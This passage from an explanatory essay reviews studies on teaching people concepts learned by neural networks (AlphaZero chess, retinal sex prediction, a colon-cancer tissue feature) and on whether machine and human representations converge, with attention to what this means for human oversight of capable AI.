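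where *T* is the length of the line. The quantity *‖v‖₁* is the sum of the numbers in *v*, ignoring minus signs. Making it small pushes most of the numbers to zero, so the concept depends on only a few activations. (A vector of nothing but zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so a working version has to require some gap between the two scores.)

Suppose a layer had just three activations, with values 2, 5 and 1 after a chosen move and 2, 3 and 4 after a rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) meets the condition because it gives the chosen move a score of 5 and the rejected move a score of 3. But (0, 0, −1) also meets it, with scores of −1 and −4. One comparison leaves many possible concepts, and the real layers have 16,384 activations each. Schut and colleagues therefore compared the chosen line with several rejected lines that branched off at different moves, and each comparison ruled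 out more vectors.

Schut and colleagues searched for concepts in two late layers of AlphaZero's network. They chose these layers because the activations varied in more independent directions for positions from AlphaZero's games than for positions from grandmasters' games. The counts were 8,269 and 7,857 in one layer, and 6,771 and 6,544 in the other. Schut and colleagues treat this difference as evidence that machine-only concepts exist. The evidence is weak, because a direction need not correspond to a concept, and a sample of games doesn't include everything the players understand.

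To improve the chance of finding advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions differed by 75 points on the Elo scale, a measure of chess strength, so the stronger one should win about 61 per cent of the points in games between them.

### Which concepts reached the grandmasters

This search produced many vectors, including some that represented well-known ideas and some that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues used two tests to narrow them down.

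The researchers first tested whether another network could learn each concept. For each vector, they collected *prototypes*, positions in which AlphaZero's preferred line scored higher on the concept than a rejected line at every step. They then chose a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that could play chess but picked the same move as its teacher in fewer than a fifth of the test positions for that concept. They trained the student to imitate the teacher's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

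The students learned the successful concepts quickly. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes raised them to a level that AlphaZero would have needed 10,000 to 250,000 more rounds of self-play training to reach. They also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. The prototypes therefore taught general chess skill as well as one concept, which makes the grandmasters' results harder to interpret.

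The second test was for novelty. Schut and colleagues took the main directions in which positions from human games vary inside the network, *h₁, h₂* and so on, and the corresponding directions for AlphaZero's games, *a₁, a₂* and so on. They tried to reconstruct each concept vector as a weighted sum of the first *k* directions of each kind, and compared the errors that remained:

*novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖ − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖*

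Here *β* and *γ* are the weights that make each error as small as possible. A positive score means that the concept can be reconstructed with less error from AlphaZero's games than from human games. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every *k* they tried, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first test. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would have passed the first test and 17 or 18 both.

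The score measures novelty by what people play rather than what they know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but avoid it because it seems too risky against a human opponent.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants were grandmasters who held or had held world championship titles. Schut and colleagues gave each of them three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and asked for the best continuation. In the second phase, the grandmasters saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts, or told the grandmasters which puzzles belonged together. They counted an answer as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

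| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The published table lists the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16 rather than 7 out of 15. The true total may therefore be 24 of 52, which would hardly change the result.

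One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for one concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the puzzles before the lesson, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where a black pawn could attack it by advancing to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The detour drew the pawn forward, which weakened the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen, worth nine points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and still stood better. Without the pawn on h6, it would have been losing. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice near its own king. The grandmaster thought the idea useful but "not natural".

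The grandmasters failed to learn other concepts. They improved on eight of the thirteen, showed no change on three, and got worse on two. An earlier version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, describes an unsuccessful lesson about favouring space over material. Space is the room that a player's pieces have to move in, and material is the total value of those pieces. Every grandmaster knows both terms and the ideas behind them, so the hard part was presumably judging when extra space is worth giving up material.

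### What the chess results can support

The gain was 22 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 40 if each puzzle is treated as an independent test. The grandmasters probably improved, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

The puzzles were not independent, because each player answered at least a dozen and each concept supplied several. The first grandmaster accounts for five of the eleven extra correct answers. Without that player, accuracy rises from about 33 to 49 per cent, and the interval runs from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 38. The result is similar when counted by concept. Gains outnumbered losses eight to two, but a split at least that uneven would occur about 11 per cent of the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

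Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The standard error looks too small. The usual formula gives at least about 0.32 for eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of eleven puzzles. The result could still be significant with a standard error of 0.32, though much less clearly. Outsiders can't settle this because the researchers have kept the individual answers private.

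Results for single concepts are even weaker evidence. Someone with a one-in-four chance of solving each puzzle would go from solving none of four puzzles to solving at least two of four about one time in twelve. Across thirteen concepts, about one such jump should occur by chance.

The study also had no human control group, although the researchers did compare student networks trained on a concept with networks trained on random positions. The grandmasters may simply have learned in the second phase that strange-looking moves scored well on this test. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players of this strength look for such moves anyway. The prototypes might also have taught the grandmasters something more general than the intended concepts, since they made the student networks better at random positions too. A useful control group would have studied random AlphaZero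 positions, or prototypes of other concepts, before taking the same final test.

Eight successes in thirteen is also not an estimate of the share of AlphaZero's concepts that people can learn. The researchers had searched only for concepts that a short linear formula could express, and had discarded every candidate that failed to teach a network from examples. People might have learned some of the discarded concepts from a different kind of lesson. Other discarded candidates were probably familiar ideas or no concept at all, so we can't use the number of candidates to work out how many concepts AlphaZero has.

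If the lessons worked, the grandmasters learned to use the concepts but not to explain them. Schut and colleagues give their own description of the concept behind the two puzzles above, but admit that what the positions have in common may not be clear. They also compared the new concept with ones that people had already labelled, and found links to space and to recapturing pieces. These clues are useful, but nobody could use them to tell whether AlphaZero had applied the concept wrongly.

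### Telling men's eyes from women's

Ophthalmologists can't tell from a photograph of a healthy retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, whether the patient is a man or a woman, but neural networks can. This ability has no medical use, but it suits a teaching experiment because answers can be checked against the patient's records, whereas in the chess study both the lessons and the correct answers came from AlphaZero.

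In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues developed such a network with 4,746 photographs. They then used two kinds of image to form ideas about what it had learned. Heat maps showed that it responded mostly to the blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The researchers also had a program alter photographs until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained a sharper optic disc and thick, tube-like shapes that resembled blood vessels.

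Such pictures are easy to misread, so Delavari and colleagues used them only to generate hypotheses. They listed 14 possible measurable differences between men's and women's eyes and tested them on 100 new photographs. Nine passed, and a second test on another 400 photographs confirmed five of those. In men, the visible blood vessels were longer in total, had more branches and branching points, and covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker in men.

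The second test was important because the first had exaggerated the differences between men's and women's eyes. The gap in branching points was about one standard deviation in the first set of photographs but only 0.3 standard deviations in the second, where men averaged 349 and women 333. With a gap that small, choosing the eye with more branching points would identify the man in about 58 per cent of pairs.

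Delavari and colleagues taught the new features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each person saw 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one male and one female eye, and picked the male eye. They then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback, before judging another 100 pairs without feedback. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6 to 65.9 per cent, and the novices' from 52.0 to 66.2 per cent.

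This study had no control group either, but that matters less than in the chess study, because both groups began at chance and repeating the test without feedback would be unlikely to raise their scores by 14 points. A control group could have shown whether the descriptions of the features helped or whether practice alone was enough. Both groups scored higher during practice (74 per cent for the ophthalmologists and 80 for the novices) than afterwards, so they may have relied partly on the feedback, or the practice pairs may have been easier.

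Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this to chick sexing. Schut and colleagues, by contrast, recruited champions because they expected that only people who already knew a great deal about chess could grasp AlphaZero's concepts.

### How much of the network's ability people acquired

The usual measure of a network like this is the area under the curve (AUC). For the retina task, the AUC is the chance that the network gives a random man's photograph a higher "male" score than a random woman's. The people in the experiment also had to pick the man's photograph from a pair, so their accuracy can be compared directly with the AUC. The network scored 65.8 per cent on one collection of photographs and 72.8 per cent on another. After 15 minutes of training, people matched the lower figure.

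Delavari and colleagues say this is consistent with people having learned everything the researchers had drawn from the network. But equal accuracy doesn't show that the people and the network used the same features, since they might have been right about different pairs. The researchers confirmed that the five features differ between men and women, but this doesn't show that the network relies on them.

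Their network was also a weak one because they had few photographs. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network on 173,819 and reached an AUC of 93 per cent. They also cite a network from 2018 that used nearly 1.8 million and reached 97. A simple formula gives the share of a machine's advantage that a lesson passes on:

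*share = (people after − people before) / (machine − people before)*

For the ophthalmologists, measured against their own network's better result, this share is (65.9 − 51.6) / (72.8 − 51.6), or 67 per cent. Against the network with an AUC of 97 per cent, it falls to 31 per cent. The comparison is rough because the networks and the people saw different photographs. Still, it shows that a lesson drawn from a weak system can easily look complete.

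Some of the missing advantage may lie in features that people could learn but nobody has yet described. Korot and colleagues cite an earlier study that fed measurements chosen by people, such as the angles of blood vessels, into a statistical formula and reached an AUC of 78 per cent. That figure may be too high, because Delavari and colleagues point out that the study tried about 40 measurements without correcting for chance findings. If the figure is roughly right, features that people can describe carry more information than the newly trained ophthalmologists could use by eye.

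The rest may depend on patterns that people can't see. Korot and colleagues suggest that the network combines tiny variations across a whole photograph in a way that is "impossible for humans to match", though they didn't test this by trying to teach anyone. They report that their network correctly classified 77 per cent of photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to assess, so it can evidently use information that experts find hard to see. However, its accuracy fell from 86.5 per cent to 78.6 per cent on photographs from another hospital, and to 69.4 per cent on those in which disease affected the centre of the retina.

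The Vancouver group has since studied whether an eye disease caused by diabetes looks different in men and women, a question that could affect patients. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) applies neural networks to 2,967 photographs of the retina.

### A warning sign in colon cancer

After surgery for colon cancer, doctors decide which patients need chemotherapy. It can help people whose cancer is likely to return, but it has serious side effects. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) developed a system to predict survival from microscope slides of tumours. They used 3,652 cases and gave the system the patients' outcomes without specifying which tissue features to look for.

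The system reached an AUC of about 70 per cent in one group of new patients and 69 in another. Doctors can already predict survival fairly well from facts such as the patient's age and how far the cancer has spread. Adding the system's score to these facts raised the AUC by only 5.5 points in the first group (from 67.8 to 73.3 per cent) and 3.8 points in the second (from 68.3 to 72.1).

The established facts explained just 18 per cent of the variation in the system's scores. To find out what else the scores might depend on, Wulczyn and colleagues used a second network, which rates how similar images are, to sort small patches of tissue into 200 kinds. They then measured how much of each kind every patient's slides contained. Together, the 200 kinds explained 73 per cent of the variation in one group of patients and 80 per cent in the other. Ten of them alone explained about 60 per cent.

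Three pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, examined sample patches from these ten groups. The group most strongly associated with high risk showed small clusters of tumour cells next to fat. The cells had lost much of their resemblance to normal tissue. Wulczyn and colleagues named this the *tumour adipose feature* (adipose tissue is fat). People identified it in image patches with 87 to 95.5 per cent accuracy. Predictions based only on a computer's measurement of this feature had an AUC of 66.1 per cent in one set of patients and 68.2 in the other, close to the full system's 69.8 and 68.6.

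These figures show only that the feature is associated with the system's scores, not that it is what the system had learned, because the groups of patches came from the second network. The AUC for the feature alone also doesn't show how much of the extra four or five points the feature supplies, because it may overlap with what doctors already measure.

*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested whether pathologists could use the feature without a computer. Two pathologists, with 8 and 12 years of experience in this field, studied example patches and practised on archived cases. They then examined slides from 258 patients at an Italian hospital under an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes. For each patient, they recorded whether the feature was absent, present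 in one place, present in several places or widespread.

They chose the same one of these four categories in 72 per cent of cases. When the question was only whether the feature was widespread, they agreed in 90 per cent. Two people who both say "no" most of the time will often agree by chance, so researchers usually report a corrected figure called kappa:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

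Chance agreement was about 68 per cent, so kappa was (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 on ordinary slides for one established warning sign, the spread of tumour cells into small vessels.

The pathologists' scores also predicted survival. After eight years, 40 of the 63 patients with the widespread feature had died, compared with 81 of the other 195. After adjusting for the stage of the cancer, patients with the widespread feature died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without it (this is the hazard ratio, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.23 to 2.85). For deaths from the cancer itself, the hazard ratio was 2.29, but only 36 such deaths were recorded and the interval was wide, at 1.09 to 4.70. Patients who had the feature in one place or several places fared no worse than those without it, so the pathologists needed to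 learn to judge how widespread the feature was as well as to recognise it.

The result held in a hospital and country that were not involved in finding the feature. It doesn't show how much of the original system's ability the pathologists had acquired, because L'Imperio and colleagues compared the pathologists' scores with survival and not with the system's predictions for the same patients. Two pathologists are also too few to show how well others would learn the feature, especially since these two had practised together.

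A different network seems to respond to a similar feature. In *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied risk scores for more than 4,000 patients. Among 196 American patients, the network gave higher scores to tumours with the adipose feature and to tumours whose cells directly touched fat cells. Tumours with direct contact also scored higher in a group of German patients. A feature is less likely to be a quirk of one network when separately trained networks respond to it.

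This is still a correlation, and the scores also rose with several familiar signs of aggressive cancer. They differed between ethnic groups, and the network rated a disproportionate share of Black patients as high-risk, though some groups were small. A pathologist who had learned to look for tumour cells near fat could not tell from that feature alone whether the difference reflected the disease or a fault in the network.

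### Comparing the three lessons

The three studies used different tests, so their results are only loosely comparable.

| Concept | Level reached | Evidence of learning | Share of the machine's advantage passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Use, with little explanation | 25% of puzzles correct before, 47% after | About 29% on these puzzles, unknown in real games |
| Male and female retinas | Recognition, with a description of the features | About 52% of pairs correct before, 66% after | At least 67% for the network studied, about 31% for the strongest network |
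| Tumour adipose feature | Recognition, and use in predicting survival | 90% agreement on whether it was widespread | Unknown |

The chess figure comes from the same formula. AlphaZero scores 100 per cent on the puzzles by definition, because the correct answer is whatever AlphaZero would play. Its real advantage over a grandmaster is its strength over whole games, and nobody measured whether the grandmasters won more games after their lessons. Some of that strength comes from the amount of search AlphaZero does, which people can't learn from lessons.

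The pathologists came closest to explaining what they had learned. They could point to the cells and the fat, and another pathologist could check what they had seen, but they couldn't say why the combination is dangerous. L'Imperio and colleagues mention one proposed way that fat tissue might help the cancer spread, and call for more research. The ophthalmologists could likewise describe a difference in blood vessels, but didn't know what causes it.

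In all three cases, the learners already knew most of the simpler concepts that made up the new ones. Pathologists knew what fat and tumour cells looked like, ophthalmologists could see blood vessels, and Schut and colleagues found that AlphaZero's concepts often combined familiar chess ideas in unfamiliar ways. The successes are therefore good evidence that people can learn new combinations of familiar concepts, but weaker evidence that they can learn clusters of concepts that have to be learned together, like those in the theory of phlogiston.

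None of the studies tested whether learners could catch the machine's mistakes, and partly learning a concept may help very little with that. If a network judges 97 per cent of pairs of retinas correctly, an ophthalmologist judges 66 per cent correctly, and their errors are unrelated, then in 10,000 pairs the network makes 300 mistakes, and the ophthalmologist gives the right answer in 198 of those cases. But the ophthalmologist also wrongly disagrees with the network on 3,298 other pairs. The ophthalmologist is therefore right in only about 6 per cent of disagreements, and a hospital that reviewed them all would spend most of its effort on the ophthalmologist's errors.

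## Comparisons of machine and human representations

If machines' concepts become more like human ones as systems improve, overseers may continue to need only short lessons like those for the grandmasters, ophthalmologists and pathologists. If the concepts become less like human ones, overseers will have more to learn with each new system. Researchers have looked for a trend by comparing how neural networks and people represent the same things.

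### How to compare two representations

Researchers compare two networks by looking at which inputs each one represents similarly. They can't match the activations one to one, because the networks may have different numbers of activations, in no common order.

Suppose a network represents three photographs with two activations each: a dog (5, 0), a goldfish (3, 4) and an orange (4, 3). Cosine similarity, a common measure, multiplies the matching activations of two photographs, adds the results and divides by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squares, which is 5 for all three photographs. The dog and the goldfish therefore score (5 × 3 + 0 × 4) / (5 × 5), or 0.6. A similarity matrix is a table of the scores for every pair. Here are the network's scores beside a person's ratings, which are invented for this example.

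| Pair | Network | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and goldfish | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Dog and orange | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Goldfish and orange | 0.96 | 0.20 |

*Representational similarity analysis* correlates the two columns. The network and the person rank the pairs very differently, with a rank correlation of −0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1.

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* measures how far two representations match in which items are closest to each item. In the network's representation, the orange is the nearest neighbour of both the dog and the goldfish, while in the person's, the dog and the goldfish are nearest to each other. Only the orange has the same nearest neighbour in both, the goldfish, so the overlap is one in three. With *n* items and *k* neighbours for each, the overlap expected by chance is *k*/(*n* − 1), which is one in two here.

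In an *odd-one-out* test with three items, the odd one is the item left out of the most similar pair. Given a dog, an orange and an orange-coloured animal, the network picks the dog, perhaps because the other two are the same colour, and the person picks the orange because the other two are animals.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for convergence. It proposes that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave, because the hypothesis treats photographs and sentences as shadows of the same world.

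Huh and colleagues found that among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had representations more similar to each other. They also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Language models that were better at predicting text grouped the captions more like vision models grouped the pictures. But the overlap reached only 0.16, meaning that a language model and a vision model shared, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours.

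Huh and colleagues expect convergence because fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one. They also think that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that training favours simple solutions. They prove a version of the claim for an idealised world, in which a network learns to tell observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. The best such network makes the similarity of two observations *a* and *b* equal, up to a constant, to

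*log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]*

If forks appear in 1 per cent of scenes, knives in 1 per cent and both in 0.5 per cent, they appear together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and their similarity is log 50. If every event has exactly one picture and one description, these frequencies are the same in pictures and in words, and networks trained on either will learn the same similarities.

This assumption doesn't hold in the real world, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a photograph can't express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and captions leave out some of what a photograph conveys. Still, the argument works quite well for colour. Networks that learn only from which colour words occur together in text, or only from which colours occur together in photographs, place colours at distances that resemble the ones people see.

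### Tests of the hypothesis

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some similarity scores rise with a network's size even when the representations have no real similarity. A larger network describes each picture with more numbers, so more of them match another network's by chance. It also has more layers, which raises the score because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recalculated the score each time. They then set the zero of the corrected score at the level that only 5 per cent of shuffled scores exceed. If the raw score is 0.40 and that level is 0.25, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.20.

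The correction lowered the correlation between a standard measure of overall similarity and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place near each other, but not in the distances between those items.

Even this agreement may be coarse. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million pictures, so that a vision model could find a car in the same pose and a language model could find a caption about the same make. The overlap between one such pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. The paper also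 found that recent language models no longer became more like vision models as their scores on reasoning tests rose, although the trend partly continued with scores for predicting text.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Looking for ten neighbours among 15 million items is a much stricter test than looking for ten among 1,024, which accounts for at least part of the fall. They also show that correcting the best match over all layers can remove a real trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, overall similarity still rose with the size of the language model after correction. It is therefore still unclear whether networks are converging on the same overall arrangement. The evidence is good for broad categories but poor for fine distinctions between pictures and text.

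*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a philosophical criticism that applies to all of these scores. It warns that matching patterns may be spurious correlations, and recommends studying what a representation does within the whole system. For example, two networks could group pictures in the same way while only one of them uses the grouping to produce its output.

### Translating between networks without a dictionary

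If two networks arrange texts in nearly the same pattern, it should be possible to match the patterns without knowing what any item means. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to summarise texts. They had embeddings from two models, but for different texts, so they had no examples of correct translations. They trained a translator to turn the first model's embeddings into lists that looked like the second model's and kept the similarities between texts. Translating an embedding into the second model's form and back also had to restore the original.

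The translator was then tested on new passages of the same kind, each with 8,192 possible matches. For models built on different base networks, the right match came out closest 82 to 100 per cent of the time. On medical records, which were unlike the training texts, this fell to between 1 and 60 per cent. Translation to and from a model trained partly on images ranged from almost no correct matches to 72 per cent. (Training was unstable, and Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.)

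This translation works with less evidence than Quine's linguist had, since the linguist could at least see the rabbit. But all these models learned from human writing, and translating one model's lists of numbers into another's would help an overseer only if people already understood one of the two models.

### Natural latents

The experiments show that some translation works, but not when it has to. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that guarantee it. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe two parts of the world, *X₁* and *X₂*. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a *latent*, a variable that the agent infers but doesn't observe. Alice's latent, *Λ*, is natural if it meets two conditions:

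- *Mediation:* *P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)*. Once Alice knows *Λ*, neither part tells her anything more about the other.
- *Redundancy:* *Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)*. Alice could work out *Λ* from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container approximately meets both conditions. Anyone can estimate it from either end of the container, and once they know it, they can learn almost nothing more about the molecules at one end from those at the other.

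Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X₁* and *X₂*, and Bob's latent also meets the mediation condition. If Alice's latent is natural, then by the theorem Bob's latent completely determines it. Bob's latent must contain everything *X₁* and *X₂* have in common, or it would not fully explain their connection. Alice's latent can be worked out from either one alone, so it is part of what they have in common. The converse is also true. Bob could use a complete record of either *X₁* or *X₂* as his latent, since both satisfy mediation. His latent is therefore certain to determine Alice's only if hers can be worked out from *X₁* alone and also from *X₂* alone.

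The result still holds approximately when its conditions are met with small errors. Wentworth and Lorell take a coin with an unknown bias and ask whether heads or tails came up more often in 1,000 flips. A second 1,000 flips nearly always gives the same answer, so seeing them leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first answer, compared with 1 bit for one toss of a fair coin. The theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that answer.

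If a human concept is a natural latent, a machine that meets the theorem's assumptions must have the information needed to reconstruct it. This is a reason to expect machines to contain many human concepts. For a concept that only the machine has, the theorem would need to guarantee that people have the information to reconstruct it, and its assumptions seem doubtful in that case. A superhuman system may predict better than people do, so the two would not agree on what they will observe. People may also be unable to explain the connection between the two parts, which is often what it means to lack the concept, as with the child who had not yet learned about density.

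Some connections have no natural latent. Where one exists, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone could find or understand it. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents still have to do the "hard work" of finding out which words refer to which latents. They also suggest that minds with limited capacity will tend to use natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that explain a connection. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

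### Better classifiers are not always more human

Comparisons with people give less support to convergence than comparisons between networks. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compares networks' odd-one-out choices with those of 5,301 people, covering 1,854 kinds of object. People often disagree about whether a knife, a table or a candelabra is the odd one out, so even a perfect model could match only about 67 per cent of their choices. Guessing would match 33 per cent. How well the networks matched people had a correlation of just 0.099 with their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of classifying photographs. A network's training data and training objective affected the match far more than its size did.

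Other measures of similarity rise and then fall as networks classify images more accurately. *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?* (2022) reports that as classifiers improve, their judgements of how similar two images look move closer to people's and then further away. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, describe the same pattern in comparisons with monkeys' brains. Networks became better at predicting how neurons respond to pictures until they reached about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, and then became worse.

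Linsley and colleagues also asked people to mark the parts of a picture that helped them recognise the object, and compared these with the parts that influenced each network. A network trained to resist tiny, deliberate changes to its input matched best, capturing about half of the variation in people's markings. More accurate networks matched less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks.

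Yet the trend depends on the test. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) used 86 representations to predict people's choices as they learned about new images, and those from larger models tended to predict better. Representations that did well on this test tended to do badly on the test with marked pictures. A network can apparently come to group things more as people do even as its way of recognising them becomes less human, so an overseer might agree with its categories and still be surprised by its mistakes.

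### Features that people cannot see

Some of the differences involve patterns that people cannot see. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues altered photographs in ways that people would not notice but that made a network misclassify them, for example by mistaking a dog for a cat. They relabelled each photograph with the network's mistake and trained a new network on the collection. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified 63 per cent of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing among the ten classes. The alterations must have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs in ordinary photographs.

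In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues reported that these patterns were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images, so the patterns may be peculiar to one kind of training. The same year, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues found that people are slightly sensitive to such alterations. When asked which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, people chose the one altered to make a network classify it as a cat slightly more often than chance. People with such weak sensitivity still could not reliably oversee a decision that depended on the difference.

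A researcher can point to and measure such a pattern even when nobody can recognise it by eye. Instruments could help, as they do with X-rays, but people would then rely on a machine to detect when the concept applies.

### Does understanding peak near human ability?

Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research, has conjectured that neural networks become easier to understand as they approach human ability and harder beyond it. As Evan Hubinger described the idea in a 2019 essay, very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat better ones are harder because their concepts are muddled. On this view, the concepts become clear and familiar near human level, then increasingly alien as networks learn better concepts than people have.

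The results of Linsley and colleagues look like the later part of this curve, but they measured resemblance to brains and to people's markings, and a network can resemble a brain without anyone understanding it. Their newer networks also differ from the older ones in design and training data, so greater ability may not have caused the fall in resemblance. Training networks to use the parts of pictures that people had marked made them more like both people and monkeys, so the fall is not inevitable. In chess, the extra directions of variation in AlphaZero's games and the weaker traces of human ideas in another program's deep layers also fit the conjecture, though neither study measured how hard the networks were to understand. A proper test would train a series of increasingly capable systems in the same way and measure how well people could learn to predict each one.

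### Making networks more human

Engineers can also deliberately make a model's representations more like human ones. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) noticed that vision models were good at grouping breeds of dog but poor at broad distinctions. One model placed lizards near plants because their colours, textures and backgrounds were similar. The researchers trained a "teacher" network to imitate people's odd-one-out choices, used it to generate a much larger set of judgements, and trained other models on those.

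On questions that compared very different things, the models matched people's majority choice 36 to 57 per cent of the time before the extra training and 66 to 69 per cent after it. People agreed with one another 62 per cent of the time. A model can exceed that rate because the majority's choice is more predictable than any one person's. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from 2025, did at most slightly better than the best of the vision models without the extra training. The extra training also improved the models' performance in 32 of 40 comparisons on other tasks, including learning a new category from a single example.

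Making a model's representation of everyday pictures more human seems to do little harm and may help. But the method needs human judgements to imitate, and nobody can give the right judgements about a concept that no human has. If the method were applied to a superhuman system, it might remove the concepts that make the system superhuman. It might also leave those concepts in place in areas the test questions don't cover, which would make the system's representation look more human than it is.

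### Why everyday objects are a poor test

The odd-one-out collection covers 1,854 kinds of object, all with common English names. Its questions therefore involve only concepts that people already have, so no score on them can reveal a concept that only a machine has. People also took the photographs and wrote the captions that networks learn from, so a network could learn human categories simply to predict what people will say, and use different categories to predict what will happen.

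An average score can also hide disagreement on the few cases where a machine-only concept matters. If such a concept changes the answer to 50 questions out of 10,000, disagreeing with people on all 50 would lower the network's score by only half a percentage point. All 50 would also count as the network's errors, even where the network was right. In medicine or chess, superhuman skill probably depends on fine distinctions, which is where Koepke and colleagues found the least agreement between pictures and text.

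Huh and colleagues limit their claim of convergence to systems that do many tasks well, and expect that specialised systems may find shortcuts that other systems don't share. They predict that the representations of general systems will converge on reality rather than on human representations. If they are right and human concepts leave out part of reality, the most capable systems will become more like one another and less like humans. That would still help overseers, because what they learned about one system would also apply to others. Researchers could look for this convergence by training several systems separately on a task with known answers, such as telling men's retinas from women's, and checking whether the systems agree on the cases that people get wrong.

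## Attempts to put language models' concepts into words

A similarity score can show that a model groups things differently from people, but it doesn't describe the model's groups. In the chess, retina and cancer studies, researchers had to work out a description themselves or teach by example alone. Language models may be able to describe their own concepts, because they can write. Some researchers have taught a model a new word for a concept and asked it what the word means. Others have trained models to translate activations into sentences.

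### Whether ordinary vocabulary is enough

Hewitt and colleagues, who proposed coining words for machines' concepts, assume that people and machines think about the world differently even where they seem to agree. Familiar names such as "sentiment neuron" hide this difference, so the researchers suggest writing "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder.

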